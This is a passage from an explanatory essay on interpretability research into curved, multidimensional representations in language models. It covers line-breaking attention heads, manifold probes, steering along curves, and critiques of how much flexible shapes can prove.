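This is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. With $\alpha = 2°$ and $\varepsilon = 8$, a count of 42 and a width of 50 give the maximum of 1. A count of 20 still gives 0.72, so the peak is broad. Adding a second circle on which the angle grows five times as fast gives a total of 2 at the peak and −0.05 at a count of 20. The extra dimensions therefore sharpen the comparison.

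A single direction could not do this, because if the model stored both quantities as lengths along it, their dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 42 with a width of 50 would give the same result as a count of 30 with a width of 70, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40.

One such head is not enough to measure the remaining space, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted from the geometry that there would be others. This is good evidence that the geometric description captures something about the mechanism.

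The last step needs less curvature. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this kind of boundary correctly ranked a token followed by a line break against one that wasn't 91% of the time. For steps that depend more on meaning, such as choosing the next word, the researchers relied entirely on discrete features.

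### The complexity tax

Both descriptions of the comparison are accurate, but they differ in length. With discrete features, each head is a table of weights between count features and width features. With ten features for counts and ten for widths, the table would have 100 entries, and someone would have to notice that the large ones lie along a shifted diagonal. With curves, each head is a rotation with one offset. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra burden of stopping at the discrete description, which is true but needlessly complicated.

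However, the researchers used the complicated description to find the simpler one. They first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress. They were looking for single directions, and they didn't know that the model kept the line width separate from the character count, or that it stored the width only at line breaks. The dictionary features led them to the right quantities. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until tests on artificial text showed what each one did.

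The researchers describe the result as an existence proof rather than a general method. Fitting a curve is straightforward when the variable is known and measurable, as with character counts, but for concepts that are hard to put in order, it takes a lot of time and may not be possible.

The discrete features were also less arbitrary than the tilings of a circle in earlier examples. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, perhaps because a line has a definite start. Some features split further by line width. For this curve, a stable list of overlapping ranges may be a reasonable substitute for the geometry, except when one wants to understand the comparison.

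### Probes that learn a curve

An ordinary linear probe for the release year of a song looks for a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot x + b$ close to the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose which function of the year to predict. The method minimises

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\, dz$$

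where $x_i$ is an activation, $z_i$ is the year, and $f$ is a smooth function built from polynomial pieces. The second term discourages large weights, and the third discourages functions that wiggle. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect but useless solution.

After finding the best function, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A separate regression then finds the direction $u_k$ that each function $f_k$ contributes to the activation. Together they give the curve

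$$\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z)$$

For a flat weekly cycle, the first two functions would be the cosine and sine of the time of the week. Each reading is still a dot product, but the probe takes several of them and learns what their combination represents.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the activations best predicted a function that was almost the year itself, so the ordinary probe had already found the best single reading. The other functions describe how the years curve away from a straight line. For places, the activations predicted the best function more accurately than either latitude or longitude.

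The data determine the functions only up to a rotation. To make them easier to interpret, Modell chose a rotation that keeps each function close to zero over most of its range. The resulting functions separated decades and picked out many individual states. So the easiest way to describe even a fitted manifold was to divide it into labelled pieces.

To steer the model towards a target year $z$, Modell multiplied $\phi(z)$ by 100 and added it to the activation at the last token of a title. This moved the model's answers towards the target with some success in the earlier layers, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The method still steers by adding a vector, but the vector is different for every year. It also needs a known value for every example and, in the largest models, perhaps tens of thousands of examples.

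### Steering along a curve

An alternative is to move the activation along the curve itself. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this with movement in a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, and ran the comparison in four steps:

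1. Average the activations in layer 28 for each answer, and fit a smooth curve through the averages.
2. Fit another curve to the probabilities that the model normally gives to the possible answers.
3. Replace the activation with 50 successive points between two answers, either on the first curve or on a straight line.
4. Measure how far the model's probabilities stray from the second curve, and add this up along the path.

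| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Lower scores mean more natural outputs, and on average the curve did 2.8 times better. As the activation moved along the curve, the most likely answer went through the days in order, whereas on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary with an interactive demonstration, includes a straight path on which the model predicts words that are not days.

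The straight line and the curve start and end at the same points, so both reach the intended answer. The curve is better only between those points, which matters for an age or a temperature but much less for someone who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tried the reverse, searching for activations that would make the model's probabilities follow their natural curve, without using the location of the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

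The method also works on surfaces. In one test, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model random walks on it. They fitted a curved sheet to the activations, and moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row but barely changed the column. In another test, they trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Moving along the curve of car positions made the car drive smoothly up the hill, while moving in a straight line produced blurred images and sudden jumps.

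In all these cases, the researchers knew the order of the values in advance. In the language tasks, the concept was also the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested the method on concepts such as refusal or flattery, which have no known order of values to fit the curve to.

### Steering within a block

A block dictionary offers a way to steer without ordering the values first. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues trained one with 16 dimensions per block on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. When they prompted SDXL for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at different points during generation, it produced different kinds of pretzel.

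For hats, men and cups of coffee, Fel and colleagues fitted a flexible grid to the activations within the block and generated an image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, so the block has an orderly layout, but the grid's axes had no interpretable meaning. The researchers expected this, since two meaningful axes would suggest two separate concepts, each with its own direction.

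This makes block steering better suited to exploring variations than to requesting a particular one. A user who wants a "wider brim" has to look through regions of the block for it, because no setting produces it directly. Fel and colleagues argue that images stay natural because the steering stays in parts of the block that normally occur. They present this as a consequence of their assumptions and support it with example images, not with a score like the one for weekdays.

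### When a straight line is enough

A network can also use only part of a curved representation. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers largely through linear representations, even though it places the numbers on a curve.

In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) explored why the rest of the curve might exist by training a network with a single attention layer to report the largest number so far in a sequence. The network has to find the largest number and output which number it is.

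Finding the largest number requires only one direction. The network can put number $i$ at $a_i p$, where $p$ is a fixed vector and $a_i$ grows with $i$. But if the network then scores each possible answer $j$ with a dot product, the score is

$$a_i\,(p \cdot u_j)$$

where $u_j$ is the vector for answer $j$. The same $j$ has the highest score for every $i$, so the network would always give the same answer. It needs further dimensions to tell the numbers apart. (An offset for each answer would also solve this problem, but networks with one still learned a similar curve.)

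In the trained network, one direction held 70% of the variance and encoded order, while the remaining dimensions formed a curve that encoded identity. The researchers copied each part separately from a larger number's representation into a smaller number's. Copying the order part made the smaller number keep winning comparisons it should have lost to later numbers in 40% of the relevant positions, and changed the reported identity in fewer than 1%. Copying the rest changed the identity in 92% and the order in fewer than 3%.

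Hindupur, Fel and Ba call this a "clay-like" view of a manifold, rather than a "crystal-like" one, in which its whole shape matters. Their swaps changed one operation at a time without preserving the shape. They also found that a linear probe could explain 98% of the variance in the number's value, although its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the one that controlled the comparison. A probe, linear or curved, can therefore read a value accurately without showing which part of the representation the network uses.

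The network is tiny, so this shows only that such a division can arise, but it fits well with the line-breaking study. Finding the larger of two numbers requires only a line, while detecting that two counts differ by about eight requires a rotation, which needs at least two dimensions, so the simplest unit may depend on the operation as well as the concept.

Whether the larger units are simple also seems to depend on the model. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that bracket depth and table columns lie almost on a line in two Gemma models and in Qwen3-4B. Indentation and table rows took two to four dimensions in the Gemma models but collapsed to one in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) reports that keeping only the part of each activation that locally fits the linear hypothesis improved every result tested on Qwen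 but made arithmetic worse in OLMo and LLaMA.

### Two views of what counts as simple

Chris Olah wrote in notes published by Anthropic that most interpretability methods can adapt to multidimensional features with little change, as long as contributions still add up and scale. If they didn't, questions such as how to interpret a network's weights would be open again. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Swapping subspaces works, probes for fixed values work, and Gurnee and colleagues could use ordinary matrix multiplication to analyse how attention heads act on curves.

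Olah also pointed out that nearby points on a curve are almost parallel, so a network that has to tell them apart may bend the curve into more dimensions than its shape seems to need. Even if the first few principal components show a clean circle, the remaining ones, which can look like noise, may be what gives the points the right distances from each other. For example, a two-dimensional picture of the six-dimensional curve of character counts would leave out the dimensions that make the comparison sharp.

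Goodfire makes the stronger claim that the geometric object is often the simpler description. In *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), it gives the example of words that rhyme with "-ore", which lie on a manifold running from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor ones such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder needs 23 directions to rebuild this manifold. None of their labels is about rhyme; they include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", the names of parties in legal opinions and the boundaries between HTML tags.

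It is hard to argue that the labels describe this manifold more clearly than the phrase "a manifold of rhymes" does. But the phrase is short partly because it leaves out the manifold's shape, which someone has to specify before using the description. Description length would include the bits needed to specify that shape, and the comparisons so far cover flat blocks rather than fitted curves.

### How much a flexible shape can prove

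A more serious objection is that shapes that are flexible enough can fit anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved a version of this for tests of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. In these tests, researchers learn a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap the value of one variable between inputs and check whether the network's output changes as it would under the algorithm.

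If the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network passes the test for every algorithm. Roughly, as long as different inputs give different activations, the map can identify the input and carry out the algorithm on its own. Language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a grammatical task they could not perform. Linear maps avoid this problem because they are too simple to carry out the algorithm.

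Wurgaft and colleagues answer that a manifold has to fit the activations that occur naturally, which helps to exclude such solutions. This is a real constraint, and a smooth curve through averages is far less flexible than an arbitrary map. But such a curve can still fit points that have no meaningful arrangement. In the 64 dimensions they used, a smooth loop can pass through seven points in any of 360 orders, and the researchers chose calendar order.

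Some of their evidence would look similar even if the answers had no geometry. For ages, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.36. But if all the averages were equally far apart in both spaces, distance along either curve would just count the steps between two ages. The correlation between those distances would still be almost perfect, and the straight-line distances would all be the same. The steering scores have a related weakness, since a path through the average for Tuesday will make the model output "Tuesday". Repeating the tests with the values in scrambled order would show how much of the advantage comes from the geometry.

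Another safeguard is to leave some values out of the fit and predict where they lie. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) fitted a sphere to the activations of models with about 100 billion parameters for objects in the night sky, then tested it on objects they had left out. In the best cases, the median error was 12 to 21 degrees. A shape that could fit any data would be unlikely to place new objects even roughly correctly.

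Choosing coordinates is a separate problem. A curve leaves open only the starting point, the scale and which way to count, but there are infinitely many ways to draw a grid on a surface. For the 5 × 5 grid of words, the researchers already knew which grid to draw. For the hats in SDXL they did not, and the axes they got had no clear meaning. The curved surface may still be one object, but a person needs some set of coordinates to describe it, and there may be no set that fits the network better than the others.

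The sky, the calendar and the character count are also shapes that people knew before they looked for them. They are therefore limited evidence of how common manifolds are, and they make the geometric description seem easier to obtain than it is. There are a few exceptions. Goodfire reports finding a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve in a model trained on epigenomic data, which records chemical marks on DNA. It also found the rhymes with a pipeline that uses no labels, but the essay on the rhymes leaves the details to later work, so it is hard to judge how many of the shapes the pipeline returns are as easy to recognise.
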